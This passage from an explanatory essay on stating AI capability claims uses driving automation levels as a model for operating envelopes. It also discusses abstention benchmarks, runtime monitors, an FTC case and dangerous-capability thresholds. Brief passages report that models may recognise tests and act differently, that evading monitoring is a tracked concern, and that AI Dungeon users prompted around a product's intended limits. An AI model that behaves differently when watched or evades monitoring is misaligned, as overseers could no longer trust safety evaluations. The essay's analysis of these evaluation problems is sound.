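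A developer could still use the predictions to help choose what to test. With 20,000 runs, it could use 11,800 to test pairs of conditions and 590 to test real requests in the ten languages. The rest would allow 59 runs in each of 128 more cells, chosen because the program predicts trouble there or because a failure would be serious. Cells that fail belong in the row for tested exclusions. For most of the remaining cells, the developer would have only indirect evidence, and the envelope should list those cells.

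## Can a model recognise the edge of its envelope?

A developer can't test every combination of conditions, so any written envelope for a general-purpose model will have gaps. These gaps would matter less if the model could detect when a task was beyond its abilities and warn the customer. The driving standard describes, step by step, what a car should do when it meets conditions it can't handle.

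### What J3016 asks at the boundary

The driver decides when to use a Level 1 or 2 feature. SAE International describes Level 3 and 4 features as designed to monitor and enforce their own ODD limits, which includes not activating outside them. Its J3016 taxonomy imposes no requirements, so a feature that can't do this breaks no rule but doesn't count as Level 3 or 4.

The feature must first detect when it is about to leave its ODD. This takes some judgement because conditions on the road change quickly. In one of SAE International's examples, a Level 3 highway feature that needs visible lane lines reaches a short stretch where they have faded. It continues by other means, such as following the car ahead, and this doesn't count as leaving the ODD. When the lines fade again for longer, the feature prompts the person to take over.

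A Level 3 feature warns the person with a request to take over driving. It has to issue the request early enough for them to respond, and it can keep driving for at least several seconds afterwards. Until the request comes, the person doesn't need to watch the road. They only have to notice the alert, as people notice a ringing telephone without listening for it.

The next step is the fallback, in which a Level 3 feature relies on the person to keep driving or stop the car. A Level 4 feature may ask a passenger to drive, but it has to handle the fallback itself if the passenger is asleep. SAE International treats driving and fallback as separate functions because a system that can drive can't necessarily perform the fallback.

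If the trip can't or shouldn't continue, the fallback ends in a minimal risk condition, which is a stable, stopped state that reduces the risk of a crash. For example, a Level 4 vehicle that develops a fault turns on its hazard lights, pulls over to the shoulder, parks and calls for help. After some failures, stopping in its lane may be the best it can do.

### The same steps for a language model

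Each step has a counterpart for a language model.

| Step | Driving feature | Language model |
|---|---|---|
| Detection | Senses that it is about to leave its ODD | Recognises that a task is unsuitable |
| Warning | Alerts the person | Tells the user what the problem is |
| Fallback | Hands over to the person (Level 3) or handles it alone (Level 4) | Declines the task or hands it over |
| Minimal risk condition | Stops, off the road if possible | Leaves the work in a safe state |

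Suppose a programmer asks Heron 2, the invented coding model, to fix a small bug in an online shop. Halfway through, the fix turns out to require changing how the shop stores every customer's address, which is outside Heron's envelope. Heron should recognise this, explain it and hand the job back. But if it has already converted half the addresses, stopping there could leave the shop unable to deliver anything. To reach a safe state, it has to restore the old records, which is much easier if it has been working on a copy.

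A car can usually park safely, but a model that stops partway through a task may leave things worse than if it had never started. Before a model starts a task that involves changing files or sending messages, it therefore needs a way to back out. Factual questions are simpler because declining to answer changes nothing.

A handover also requires somebody who can take over the task. The person behind a Level 3 feature has to be qualified to drive, but a customer who wants a Polish contract translated because she can't read Polish can't take over the translation. The product would need to send the contract to a translator or, like a Level 4 feature, manage without her. The timing also differs from driving, because a programmer may leave an agent running for hours. A warning before the work starts is therefore far more useful than one at the end.

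J3016 also allows for help without a handover. In one example, a Level 4 vehicle stops because an object in its lane looks too big to drive over. A remote assistant sees through the cameras that it is an empty bag and tells the vehicle to proceed. The assistant supplies a fact but does none of the driving. A model can get similar help by asking a question, as the agents that deleted both American contacts should have done.

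### Calibration and abstention

To recognise an unsuitable task, a model needs an estimate of its chance of success. The estimate is calibrated if it matches the model's actual success rate, so that answers given with 80 per cent confidence are right about 80 per cent of the time. Majumdar makes calibration one of his requirements for AGI. Abstention means declining to answer when the estimate is too low.

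Imagine a calibrated model that receives 100 questions. It is 95 per cent confident about 60 of them and gets 57 right. It is 30 per cent confident about the other 40 and would get 12 right.

| Policy | Right | Wrong | Declined |
|---|---|---|---|
| Answer everything | 69 | 31 | 0 |
| Answer only if at least 50 per cent confident | 57 | 3 | 40 |

By abstaining, the model gives up 12 right answers and avoids 28 wrong ones. Whether that is a good trade depends on how much harm a wrong answer does. Let a right answer be worth 1, a refusal 0 and a wrong answer −c. If the chance of being right is p, answering is worth

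p − (1 − p)c,

which is positive when

p > c/(1 + c).

If a wrong answer does as much harm as a right one does good, the model should answer whenever it is more than 50 per cent confident. If the harm is four times as great as the good, the threshold rises to 80 per cent, and at 19 times it is 95 per cent. A pharmacist checking a dose therefore needs a higher threshold than somebody looking for quiz ideas, even if they use the same model. Many benchmarks give zero for both a refusal and a wrong answer, which rewards guessing because a wrong answer carries no penalty.

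Calibration alone doesn't enable a model to identify the questions it should decline. A model that reported 69 per cent confidence for each of the 100 questions would also be calibrated, since 69 of its answers would be right, but it couldn't use those scores to pick out the 40 it should decline.

### How often models guess

The testing firm Artificial Analysis measures abstention with its AA-Omniscience benchmark. According to the firm's *Intelligence Benchmarking Methodology*, the current version has 3,000 open-answer questions on subjects including law, health, business and software engineering. *AA-Omniscience v1.1* explains that the net score rewards right answers, penalises wrong ones and does not penalise refusals. The score runs from −100 to 100, and equal numbers of right and wrong answers give zero, so in effect c is 1.

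The firm also publishes a "hallucination rate", which is the share of the questions a model did not answer correctly that it got wrong, rather than declining or answering in part. GPT-6.2 Astra's rate was 59 per cent in November, according to Artificial Analysis' *OpenAI has the #2 model in the Intelligence Index* (2026). Three weeks earlier, the firm's *Gemini 4 Carbon is the new #1* (2026) gave rates of 50 per cent for Claude Opus 5.5, 11 per cent for Gemini 4 Carbon and 4 per cent for its predecessor, Gemini 4 Argon.

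These figures aren't strictly comparable, because the OpenAI and Anthropic models ran at "max" effort and the Google models at "high". "High" was the top setting available for Argon, according to Artificial Analysis' *Gemini 4 Argon* (2026), but one company's "high" may not use as much computation as another's "max".

A low rate can also mislead, since a model that refused every question would score a perfect zero. The rate makes more sense next to the share of questions the model got right. For four models, the published scores imply roughly these percentages of all questions:

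| Model | Right | Wrong | Declined or partly answered | Hallucination rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Fable 5.1 | 68 | 22 | 10 | 69 |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 65 | 17 | 17 | 50 |
| Gemini 4 Carbon | 58 | 5 | 37 | 11 |
| Gemini 4 Argon | 48 | 2 | 50 | 4 |

Fable 5.1 and Argon have the same net score, 46, but Fable 5.1 gives far more correct answers and about ten times as many wrong ones. When Argon gives a full answer, it is right about 96 per cent of the time, compared with 76 per cent for Fable 5.1. Argon is the better choice for customers if a wrong answer does them more harm than a right one does good, while Fable 5.1 is better for those who can easily check answers. Argon is a better choice than the other Google model only if a wrong answer does roughly four times as much harm as a right one does good.

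Calling all of this "guessing" is slightly unfair, because a model may give a wrong answer with high confidence when its training text contained the error. The hallucination rate counts that the same as a wild guess. The rate also covers a different set of questions for each model, and the few that Fable 5.1 misses may be unusually likely to produce confident mistakes.

The larger limitation is that AA-Omniscience tests recall of facts. A model that declines to name an obscure court case might still accept a two-week software project it can't finish. In the phone test, Claude Opus 4.7 did much worse on ambiguous tasks than on searches. The correct response to an ambiguous task was often to stop and ask.

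### Are easy tasks safe?

A developer may not be able to avoid the problem by limiting the envelope to easy tasks. *Larger and more instructable language models become less reliable*, published in *Nature* in 2024, tested several generations of the GPT, LLaMA and BLOOM families on addition, anagrams, geography, science questions and rearranging information. The models did better on questions that people found easier, but no range of easy questions was free of errors.

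The same study found that early models often avoided questions they couldn't answer. Later models, with more computing power and more training to follow instructions, got more answers right but also replaced many of those evasions with plausible wrong answers. People who checked the answers often accepted the wrong ones. An envelope that relied on the user to catch mistakes would therefore have been unsafe even for simple work.

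Those models are now very old, and abstention has improved a lot since. According to The Decoder's *Gemini 3 Pro tops new AI reliability benchmark*, only four of 40 models had a positive net score when AA-Omniscience was new, and the best, Gemini 3 Pro, scored 13. Carbon has since scored 54, on a version from which Artificial Analysis had removed questions that had become too easy. So a more capable model doesn't have to guess more, although Carbon does guess more than Argon.

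The newer results don't settle whether models can now complete any range of easy tasks without error, because a benchmark that discards its easy questions can't show this. To find out, testers would have to give models large numbers of simple tasks that nearly every model passes. The work would be dull and wouldn't produce an interesting ranking, but a customer who plans to automate a million simple tasks would still want the result.

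### A monitor for a parking car

Engineers can build a separate monitor that measures the surroundings, rather than relying on a system's own confidence. *Enhancing Uncertainty Quantification for Runtime Safety Assurance Using Causal Risk Analysis* (Bouchekir and Guzman Cancimance, 2025) presents such a monitor for the component that detects pedestrians and other obstacles in automated valet parking, where a driver leaves the car at a handover point and the car finds a space by itself.

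They first list what the car must be able to do and which conditions each ability depends on. Detecting an obstacle, for instance, depends on weather and light. They then trace each possible accident back to its causes and express those causes as quantities with limits, such as up to 0.25 centimetres an hour for light rain, visibility below 60 metres for the thickest grade of fog, and under 31 km/h for low speed.

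These quantities go into a Bayesian network, a set of linked probabilities that changes as new information arrives. While the car is moving, the network combines current sensor readings with what the engineers know about the model and its training data. It then estimates how likely the detector is to work correctly and how uncertain that estimate is. The car can therefore drive more cautiously in fog even if the detector's own confidence stays high.

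Numbers don't guarantee sensible limits, though. Bouchekir and Guzman Cancimance also use software to refine the boundaries from simulated drives, and their published example contains rules that conflict. One rule puts speeds above about 44 km/h outside the ODD. Another, for the same light, fog and sun angle, puts speeds above about 57 km/h inside it when there is little rain. A car doing 60 km/h on a dry day would be both inside and outside its ODD. (It would also be parking rather fast.)

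Aviation engineers are working on similar monitors. *Assurance Strategies for Safe AI Operation* (Torens and Gupta, 2025) describes a project at the German Aerospace Center that uses one formal ODD both to generate test scenarios, including ones at its edges, and to supervise the system in operation. The paper's premise is that a learned function is safe to use only when the conditions match those in its training data.

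That comparison is hard to make for language models because their training text is enormous and seldom public, so a customer can't check whether it contained anything like her contract. Some entries in an envelope do have a counterpart to the rain gauge. Ordinary software can identify a document's language, count its pages and check whether a search tool is responding, and it could stop a Polish document from reaching a product that only covers English. Developers could build these checks now, without waiting for models to get better at recognising their own limits.

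Vagueness, difficulty and missing facts are harder to detect than rain. A rain gauge works without recognising pedestrians, but a system can't tell whether a request is ambiguous without understanding it, which is the ability in doubt. The agents that deleted two contacts failed because they missed that there was a choice to make. A second model could check each request, using the difficulty ratings of Zhou and colleagues, but it might misread the request in the same way. A coding agent may also work for an hour before discovering that a project depends on a private framework, which no check of the original request could have revealed.

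### Would good warnings shorten the envelope?

If a model could reliably tell when it was likely to fail, its developer might reasonably specify fewer operating conditions, because the model could assess each task more precisely than any table of languages and page counts. Heron, for example, completes only 52 per cent of vague requests, so its developer excludes them. Suppose a new version still completed 52 per cent, but declined 45 per cent and failed without warning on only 3 per cent. Excluding vague requests would then do more harm than good, because a programmer could send Heron all of them and lose little when it declined.

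Level 3 and 4 driving features enforce their own limits, but SAE International still holds that an accurate description of a feature must include its ODD. People need that information to plan. A taxi that parks safely whenever it snows endangers no one, but a commuter in a snowy city needs to know about it before she sells her car. Similarly, Argon gives no full answer to about half the questions in AA-Omniscience, and a law firm would want to know whether that half includes most of the legal questions.

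The claim that a model reliably recognises its limits is also a capability claim, and it too may hold only under certain conditions. A model might sensibly decline to give a date, but fail to decline when it should in Hindi or three hours into a programming job. Showing that a model recognises its limits across the 16,000 combinations in the earlier example would take as many runs as before, although testers would count only the failures it didn't warn about. More combinations would therefore pass, including some in which the model declined everything.

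Good warnings would therefore let a developer shorten the list of exclusions, since a customer who strayed outside the envelope would find out with little harm done. But the developer would need to add two figures to the envelope for each kind of work: the share of tasks the model declines and the share it gets wrong without warning. A firm whose requests are mostly vague could then see that the new Heron would decline nearly half of them, and keep enough programmers to handle those.

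## What must a claim state when others rely on it?

People who rely on claims about what a model can do may need opposite guarantees. A programmer who relies on the envelope of Heron, the invented coding model, wants to know when it will succeed, while an official deciding whether a company may release a powerful new model wants to know that it won't help anyone make a weapon. An envelope written for the programmer is therefore of little use to the official.

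### "Can", "reliably does" and "cannot"

Here, a setup means everything that surrounds one attempt at a task, including the prompt, language, tools, scaffold and token budget. Three common claims about ability differ in how many setups they cover.

| Claim | What it means | What would disprove it |
|---|---|---|
| The model can do the task | It succeeds in at least one setup | Failure in every setup |
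| The model reliably does the task | It succeeds across all or most of the envelope | Frequent failure inside the envelope |
| The model cannot do the task | It fails in every setup an attacker could reach | One success in any of those setups |

One success proves that a model can do something, but no number of failures fully proves that it can't. A claim that a model can't do something must also describe the attacker, because a student with a free account can use far fewer setups than a government with its own data centre.

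A buyer and an official should make opposite assumptions about an untested condition. Nobody has tested Heron in Polish, so a Polish firm should assume that it may fail and look for something else. An official worried about malicious software has to assume that Heron may write it well when asked in Polish.

A low success rate also means something different when the task is dangerous. A model that succeeds once in 100 attempts is useless as a product, but an attacker can keep trying. If testers ask a model to break into a practice network 300 times and it fails every time, they can be 95 per cent confident that its true success rate is below 1 per cent. But at a rate just below 1 per cent, an attacker who made 300 attempts would have about a 95 per cent chance of succeeding at least once. To be 95 per cent confident that the attacker's chance is at most 5 per cent, the testers would need about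 17,500 failures in a row, even if every attempt is independent.

### Misusers choose their own conditions

Operating conditions written for users protect buyers, who have a reason to stay within them because they want the model to work. Someone trying to misuse the model has no such reason. *Operationalising the Definition of General Purpose AI Systems* (Uuk, Gutierrez and Tamkin, 2023) gives the example of AI Dungeon, a fantasy game built on OpenAI's GPT-3. The game was supposed to have a single purpose, but users found prompts that gave them access to GPT-3's other abilities.

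A safety case is a written argument, backed by evidence, that a system is safe enough for a particular use. It can't rely on a recommendation to use a model only for customer service in English, since a person who wants a nerve agent will ignore it. It can rely on enforced limits, such as a filter or an identity check, if testers have tried hard to get around them. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, similarly writes in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026) that whether anyone can misuse an AI system for a cyberattack or a biological weapon depends on its safeguards and how developers test them.

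A claim that a model cannot do something should state which safeguards were on during testing. A claim that holds while a company's filters are in place may be false once anyone can download the model and remove them. The claim should also state how much effort the testers made, because a larger token budget alone can raise scores considerably.

Developers need two lists, one of intended uses and one of likely misuses. Barrett, Newman and colleagues (2025) recommend both in *AI Risk-Management Standards Profile for General-Purpose AI (GPAI) and Foundation Models*, with examples of misuse that range from disinformation to nuclear weapons. They would let developers keep some details, such as security vulnerabilities, out of public documents, especially if auditors can see them. That is sensible, because a full list of the conditions in which safeguards fail would help attackers, but buyers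 still need to see the operating conditions that apply to them.

### The Workado case

For buyers, the clearest example of a missing condition comes from the US Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which enforces consumer-protection law. Workado sold a tool meant to detect whether a person or an AI had written a text. It advertised the tool as 98.3 per cent accurate, mainly to marketers and other writers, and for about a year charged $49 a month for unlimited use.

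According to the FTC's *Complaint*, Workado didn't build the model behind its tool. Students in Norway had made it for an undergraduate thesis and posted it online for anyone to use. They trained it on research abstracts, half written by people and half by ChatGPT. Workado told customers that the training material included blog posts and Wikipedia entries, and that the tool also worked on text from Claude, Bard and GPT-4.

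The 98.3 per cent figure came from a real test, but on academic text. On a mixture of human and AI writing from outside academia, the students' best result was 74.5 per cent. The model recognised only 53.2 per cent of the AI-written texts in that category. Workado had not run its own tests on the kind of writing its customers submitted.

People often quote the 53 per cent as the tool's overall accuracy, and the FTC encouraged this. When it announced the case, it gave 53 per cent as the accuracy on general-purpose content, and an official said the product "did no better than a coin toss". The FTC was correcting a claim that had lost its conditions, but it also left out a condition, because the 53 per cent in the complaint applies only to AI texts. If the 74.5 and 53.2 per cent come from one test with equal numbers of human and AI texts, the tool must have classified about 96 per cent of the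 human texts correctly. Its accuracy would then be about 92 per cent for a customer with one AI text in every ten, and 53 per cent for a customer with only AI texts.

Workado settled without admitting or denying the allegations, so no court ruled on them. The FTC approved the final order 3–0 in August 2025. Under the FTC's *Decision and Order*, Workado may not make claims about how well its AI detectors work unless it has competent and reliable evidence for them at the time. It must also email its customers about the settlement, keep its test data, and record why that data was "sufficient and appropriate given the expected use cases". That last duty comes close to requiring an operating envelope, because the company has to connect its test conditions to the conditions of use.

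Customers may not see those reasons, however. The draft order described in the FTC's *Analysis of Proposed Consent Order To Aid Public Comment* (2025) would have required Workado to post a statement of its evidence online within a day of making a claim. The final order refers to that provision by name but doesn't contain it. Two advocacy groups also asked the FTC to require independent testing, and one of them asked it to require publication of the tool's effectiveness. The FTC declined, replying that the ban on unsupported claims was enough.

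The advertisement would have been accurate with a few more words, such as "98.3 per cent on academic text", but it would have sold far fewer subscriptions to marketers.

American consumer law is less concerned with how a tool might be misused. *FTC Vacates Order Limiting AI Tool for Holding Back Innovation* (Bloomberg Law, 2025) reports that in December 2025 the FTC cancelled a 2024 order against Rytr, an AI writing assistant that could help people write fake reviews. The agency now held that possible misuse wasn't enough to condemn a tool. It enforced "reliably does" claims in one case but declined to demand a "cannot" claim from Rytr.

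### Purpose and breadth in EU law

For high-risk systems, such as software that screens job applicants, the EU's AI Act starts from an "intended purpose". This is the use the provider has in mind, including its context and conditions, as described in the provider's instructions, sales material and technical documents. The instructions must also give the system's accuracy and any known circumstances that could affect that accuracy. A provider who follows these rules has written something close to an operating envelope.

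The Act defines a general-purpose model as one that displays "significant generality" and can competently perform a wide range of distinct tasks. But the number of tasks depends on how finely someone divides them. While the law was still a draft, Uuk and colleagues looked at task lists that regulators might use. One American database of occupations has about 19,500 task statements, while a shorter list from the same database has 300 broader activities. The longer list counts "recommending" economic policies and "advising" on them as two tasks. One proposal at the time set the threshold at around ten tasks, which a fairly narrow tool could reach if near-identical tasks were counted separately.

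The developer of a general-purpose model must document the model's intended tasks, the kinds of systems it can be built into, its acceptable use rules, the form of its inputs and outputs, and information about its design and training. The developer must also give companies that build on the model enough information to understand its abilities and limits. If the model poses a "systemic risk", the developer must document test results too. These duties cover tasks and some input conditions, but they don't require a success rate for each language or a limit on the length of a job.

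Somebody who builds a product from a general-purpose model can state the missing conditions. A company that turns the model into a tool for screening applicants has to state the tool's intended purpose, much as Khlaaf recommends a separate assessment for each use. But a person who pastes 50 applications into a chat assistant may never see such a statement.

### Thresholds for dangerous capabilities

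Several AI developers have published safety frameworks that link precautions to dangerous capabilities. *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, an analysis by the research organisation GovAI, describes these frameworks as a foundation for laws in California, New York and the EU.

The thresholds for weapons usually specify whom the model would be helping. In its 2025 framework, OpenAI set its "High" level for biology and chemistry at models that could meaningfully help a novice create a known threat, compared with the tools available in 2021. Google DeepMind's threshold from the same year covered models that gave people with low to medium resources enough help, in chosen scenarios, to increase expected harm on a severe scale. Neither threshold specifies a language, a token budget or a number of attempts, so testers have to choose those conditions.

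*Frontier Capability Assessments* (2025), a report from the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, describes one way to test for such help. Novices attempt the central steps of a simulated biological attack, some with a model and some without, and testers measure how much the model raises the success rate.

The result depends heavily on which tools the comparison group may use. Suppose novices succeed 5 per cent of the time with the tools of 2021, 20 per cent with last year's AI model and 24 per cent with a new one. The new model adds 19 percentage points over the 2021 tools but only 4 over last year's model. If companies always compared a new model with the previous one, each could seem harmless while the total danger kept rising. Comparing every model with the tools available at a fixed date avoids this, although testers will find it harder every year to recreate what a novice could do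 in 2021.

Companies often support a "cannot" claim with tests that the model fails. If it can't complete the easy parts of an attack, it presumably can't complete the whole. This argument no longer holds once the model passes. According to the LessWrong post *We're actually running out of benchmarks to upper bound AI*, companies justify releasing models partly by using such tests to set an upper limit on risk. One possible remedy in the post is to test models on unsolved problems. Models could fail these tests, but failure on an open problem in mathematics is weak evidence that a model can't help with a weapon.

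Anthropic's *Risk Report* (August 2026) words its conclusions more cautiously than "cannot". One of its central claims is that the company's models are "unlikely to have strong covert capabilities". It lists as a limitation that models may recognize tests more often than the company believes. A model that behaves differently in tests could fail all of them and still succeed elsewhere, so "while unaware of the test" may be one of the hardest conditions to establish.

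### A threshold that no single model has reached

Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) also has a threshold for AI that automates AI research. *Derived from Lagging Indicators* (Zinner, 2026) explains that a company can reach it in two ways. One is to have a model that could replace all of Anthropic's research scientists and engineers at competitive cost. The other is to make two years' worth of normal progress in one year, as observed or expected by Anthropic. AI must plausibly account for a substantial part of the doubling, and the trend must seem likely to lead to even greater acceleration.

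On 9 November 2026, Anthropic's documentation for Claude Mythos 5.2 stated that the company didn't consider that model to have met the threshold. The next day, Anthropic told investors that it had met the threshold by the second route, "based on what we expect from future models". The statements are compatible because the first is about a model and the second is about a trend, but a headline saying "Claude has reached the threshold" would be wrong.

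The choice of baseline can decide the result. In its August risk report, Anthropic estimated that progress had accelerated by less than a factor of two. METR reviewed an unredacted version and calculated a factor of 1.97 from Anthropic's figures. If the baseline, the assumed normal rate of progress, had been 2 per cent lower, the factor would have been 2.01. METR thought it plausible that Anthropic had exceeded a factor of two by mid-July, though most of the relevant researchers at both organisations leaned towards thinking it hadn't.

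A forecast is a poor basis for a buyer's operating envelope, but it makes more sense for a safety threshold. By the time benchmark results prove that research has sped up, the speedup has already happened. Outsiders can't check the forecast, however. Anthropic withheld its predictions for future models from publication, and it did not specify in its filing which models it has in mind or when it expects them.

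### Limits based on pretraining loss

A single number that every company could measure would avoid many of these judgements. In November 2026, OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, proposed "common limits" based partly on pretraining loss, which measures how badly a model predicts text after the first stage of training. Companies would agree not to go below a certain loss until they had reached a specific milestone in understanding and monitoring AI behaviour.

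Anthropic's chief science officer, Jared Kaplan, replied in December, in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (2026), that loss is useful for forecasting how strong a model will be after pretraining but doesn't reflect what models learn later through reinforcement learning. The Chinese news site 凤凰网 reports his examples, which use Anthropic's own overall capability scores, in *Anthropic回应AI限速设想* (2026). OpenAI's GPT-4o and o1 had almost the same loss but scored 127 and 142.5. GPT-4.5 had a lower loss than o3 but scored 137, compared with 149 for o3. A limit on loss could therefore have stopped GPT-4.5 and allowed o3, the more capable model.

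A loss limit that applies across companies must also account for how each model splits text into tokens. Anthropic's models use many more tokens per word than OpenAI's (Davidmanheim, 2026, *OpenAI proposes "common limits" for training, but*). Suppose two models predict a sentence equally well, each with a total loss of 12. If one splits the sentence into 10 tokens and the other into 15, their losses per token are 1.2 and 0.8. A limit that forbids losses below 1.0 per token would stop only the second. Dividing the total loss by the number of characters instead would fix this, provided that both companies used the same text.

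A company could also make its loss look worse on purpose. Larsen, Lifland and Westover (2026), in *Analysis of limiting pre-training perplexity as a pacing proposal*, observe that someone could surely build an extremely capable model that never used the letter Z. It would predict ordinary English badly but might still be dangerous. They still think a loss limit is harder to cheat than a promise to write an acceptable safety case, and would support it alongside other measures.

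Kaplan also worries that companies would respond by putting more effort into reinforcement learning, which he thinks carries a greater risk of misaligned behaviour. Lorica (2026) adds in *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit* that AI's share of the work of building new models deserves as much attention as the usual performance measures. Kaplan would also track that share, the ability of finished models, and how well they can evade monitoring. These measures would also need stated conditions, but they come closer to measuring what an attacker or a careless company could do with the finished system.

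### Contracts that depend on AGI

Companies have also made commercial rights depend on capability claims. OpenAI's agreements with Microsoft, one of its largest investors, originally gave Microsoft no rights to AGI and let OpenAI's board decide when the company had built it. OpenAI defined AGI as a highly autonomous system that outperforms people at most economically valuable work. The definition didn't specify languages, tools or a success rate, so OpenAI, which had the most to gain from declaring AGI, would also have decided how to interpret it.

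The two companies changed this in October 2025. Under the new terms, an independent panel of experts would have to verify any declaration of AGI by OpenAI, and OpenAI would keep paying Microsoft a share of its revenue until the panel did so. The panel removes the conflict of interest, but its members could still disagree about whether "most" work includes jobs in Hindi or projects that last a month.

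A contract can avoid the problem by using a date. The same agreement gave Microsoft rights to OpenAI's models and products until 2032, whether or not anybody had declared AGI. Companies that want to pay for a capability would be safer naming the tasks, the test and the required success rate, as they would when buying a factory machine.

### Could an envelope become a disclaimer?

Developers can also use a more detailed claim against their customers. Suppose Heron deletes a shop's records. Its developer could point to the row in the envelope that requires professional programmers to review every change, and blame whoever approved this one. Each added exclusion lets the developer blame someone else for another kind of failure, so its lawyers would have good reason to keep adding them.

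Vague claims don't protect customers from this either, because a developer who has promised nothing specific can always blame the prompt. A developer who states an envelope has at least made a promise about performance inside it. If Heron's success rate on small Python repairs turns out to be 60 per cent, the customer can show that the developer's figure of 80 per cent was wrong.

The danger is greatest when a provider advertises a use outside the system's operating conditions. The EU's definition of intended purpose helps because it includes sales material, so a provider can't easily advertise a use and then exclude it in the manual. The FTC likewise compared Workado's claim with the marketing text that customers were submitting to its tool. A small-print note limiting the claim to academic writing would probably not have been an adequate defense.

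Some conditions are also impossible to meet in practice. If Heron produces 200 changes a day and each takes ten minutes to check, one reviewer would need more than 33 hours a day. A developer who knows this and still makes full review a condition is shifting the blame to customers. The developer should instead test Heron with the amount of review that customers actually do, and publish that success rate.

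Developers could also publish the share of real requests that fall within the claim's stated operating conditions. If 40 per cent of paying customers' requests fall outside them, the developer is charging for a lot of work that its claim doesn't cover. It should then either test the model on that work or tell customers, before they pay, that the product isn't meant for it.

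## Does an envelope contradict generality?

A developer who calls a model general and then lists the conditions in which it works may seem to be contradicting the claim, because a truly general model wouldn't need such a list. Heron, the invented coding model, has an envelope of three kinds of programming job, and it is clearly not a general intelligence.

The objection has substance, because people want a general system for work nobody planned, and a list of approved tasks can't include such work. The driving standard also seems to support it. SAE International holds that an accurate description of a Level 1 to 4 feature includes its ODD, but it exempts Level 5, the closest thing in driving to a general system. By analogy, an envelope would suit today's imperfect models, but a developer who built a truly general one could drop it.

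### What "unlimited" means at Level 5

SAE International calls Level 5 driving unconditional, or "not ODD-specific". This means the feature must be able to drive on any road in its region of the world, in all conditions in which a typically skilled person could reasonably drive an ordinary car. Its designers may not exclude particular weather, hours or places. A car can still qualify as Level 5 if it pulls over and waits for a white-out snowstorm, a flood or glare ice to clear, because a typical driver couldn't drive in those conditions either.

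So Level 5 does have limits. SAE International sets them using a reference class, a group of people whose abilities serve as the standard, instead of listing roads and weather. This is much shorter than writing down everything a typical driver can manage, but it leaves some room for argument. Drivers in northern Norway cope with roads that would stop most drivers in Florida, which is presumably one reason the definition mentions the region.

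The standard has a practical purpose, because a Level 5 car would give someone who can't drive the same mobility as a driver. A driverless taxi confined to one city centre can't do that, however well it drives, so SAE International considers "fully automated" the wrong term for it.

SAE International also makes an exception for limits unrelated to ability. A vehicle that can drive on every American road can still be Level 5 if the law keeps it out of Canada and Mexico, or if the company sees no profit in those markets. SAE International concedes that the level might be impossible to reach without an exception like this. But the exception makes the level depend on the reason for a limit, so a company whose cars struggled on Mexican roads could keep the level by saying it had no business case for Mexico.

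Finally, SAE International expects manufacturers to tell users about a feature's limitations, for example in the owner's manual, and it doesn't exempt Level 5. A feature doesn't automatically lose its level because of one road it can't drive, so a Level 5 car's manual could name such a road. In driving, at least, a feature can have a written list of limits and still qualify for the highest level.

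### Can "a skilled adult" mark the boundary of thought?

An AI developer could copy this approach and claim that its model can do any mental task that a skilled adult can do. That would settle many input conditions at once. A Polish lawyer can read a long, badly scanned contract in Polish, so the model should be able to as well. It should also cope with typing errors and ask about vague requests, as a good colleague would. The claim would not cover a page too faded for anyone to read.

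The trouble is that driving is one task. Most adults in many countries can do it, and governments test people before they let them drive alone, so "a typically skilled driver" is a fairly definite standard. "A skilled adult" is much less definite, because no person has every skill. The phrase could mean any of these:

| Standard | What the model must match | Difficulty |
|---|---|---|
| One typical adult | Whatever that person can do | Most adults can't write software or read Polish, so the model wouldn't have to either |
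| Typical skilled adults, chosen separately for each task | Lawyers at law, programmers at programming | No single person meets the standard |
| The best person at each task | The top lawyer, the top programmer | Far above what most customers need |

For each task, Morris and colleagues compare a system with adults skilled at that task, which is a higher standard than it sounds. Suppose there are 1,000 kinds of specialised mental work and each adult is skilled at three of them. A system that matches skilled adults at 900 kinds has the skills of at least 300 people. An employer might want such a system, but it is odd to call it "human-level".

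The standard also covers very long tasks. A car journey seldom lasts more than a day, but a skilled adult can spend three years on a doctoral thesis. A developer who promises whatever a skilled adult can do has therefore promised multi-year projects, while METR's longest time horizon is 27 hours, at a 50 per cent success rate. The developer would have to add a limit on task length, which would be an entry in an envelope.

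Majumdar goes further, calling "human-level" a sociological comparison that is unfit to define anything. These objections are weak reasons to give up the comparison, since drivers also differ and engineers still find "typically skilled" useful.

A boundary set by human ability also leaves out some valuable work. A car that can drive through a flood has little added value, but biologists benefit greatly from a program that predicts the shapes of proteins, which people can't do unaided. For this reason, Goldfeder, Wyder and colleagues (2026) argue in *AI Must Embrace Specialization via Superhuman Adaptable Intelligence* that human ability is too narrow a goal. So for thought, unlike driving, the reference class works better as a minimum than as the whole boundary.

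### Four accounts of generality

Researchers disagree about what generality is, and the objection to envelopes is much stronger on some accounts than on others.

| Account | Holders | What it implies for an envelope |
|---|---|---|
| The range of tasks a system does well | Morris and colleagues | The envelope shows how general the system is |
| The efficiency with which it learns new tasks | Chollet | The envelope should include a rate of learning |
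| Its performance across all computable environments | Legg and Hutter | No environment is outside the claim |
| A misleading idea | LeCun; Blili-Hamelin and colleagues | Specific claims should replace the word "general" |

If generality is a range of tasks, the objection mostly disappears. A system with a wider envelope is more general, and stating the envelope doesn't narrow it, just as listing the languages a person speaks doesn't reduce their number. Goldfeder and colleagues reply that no system with finite resources could perform directly on the range of tasks that generality would require. That would be true if generality required every conceivable task, but Morris and colleagues ask only for most of the mental tasks that people do, and people already do those with finite brains.

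*On the Measure of Intelligence* (Chollet, 2019) argues that skill alone is poor evidence of intelligence, because engineers can produce almost any level of skill with enough training data or built-in knowledge. A person who plays chess well had to learn the game, so they must be good at learning and could probably have learned many other things, whereas a chess program's skill may come entirely from engineers who built it for chess. Chollet therefore measures how efficiently a system acquires new skills, accounting for its prior knowledge, how much experience it had and how unfamiliar the tasks were.

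Suppose two models handle English contracts but not Polish ones. One could learn Polish contracts from 20 examples, and the other would need 20,000. Their envelopes are identical today, but on Chollet's account the fast learner is much more intelligent. A customer who can train the model would want to know this, so the envelope could include the number of examples needed to learn a new kind of task. A customer who needs a Polish contract read this afternoon would still care more about which tasks the model can already handle.

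Chollet's account still needs stated conditions, because it measures learning efficiency over some scope of tasks. A model might learn new languages quickly but new kinds of spatial puzzle slowly. Chollet's benchmark, ARC, consists of abstract puzzles designed to be easy for people and hard to solve from memory. Aguilera Briones warns that ARC may measure aptitude for such puzzles rather than general intelligence.

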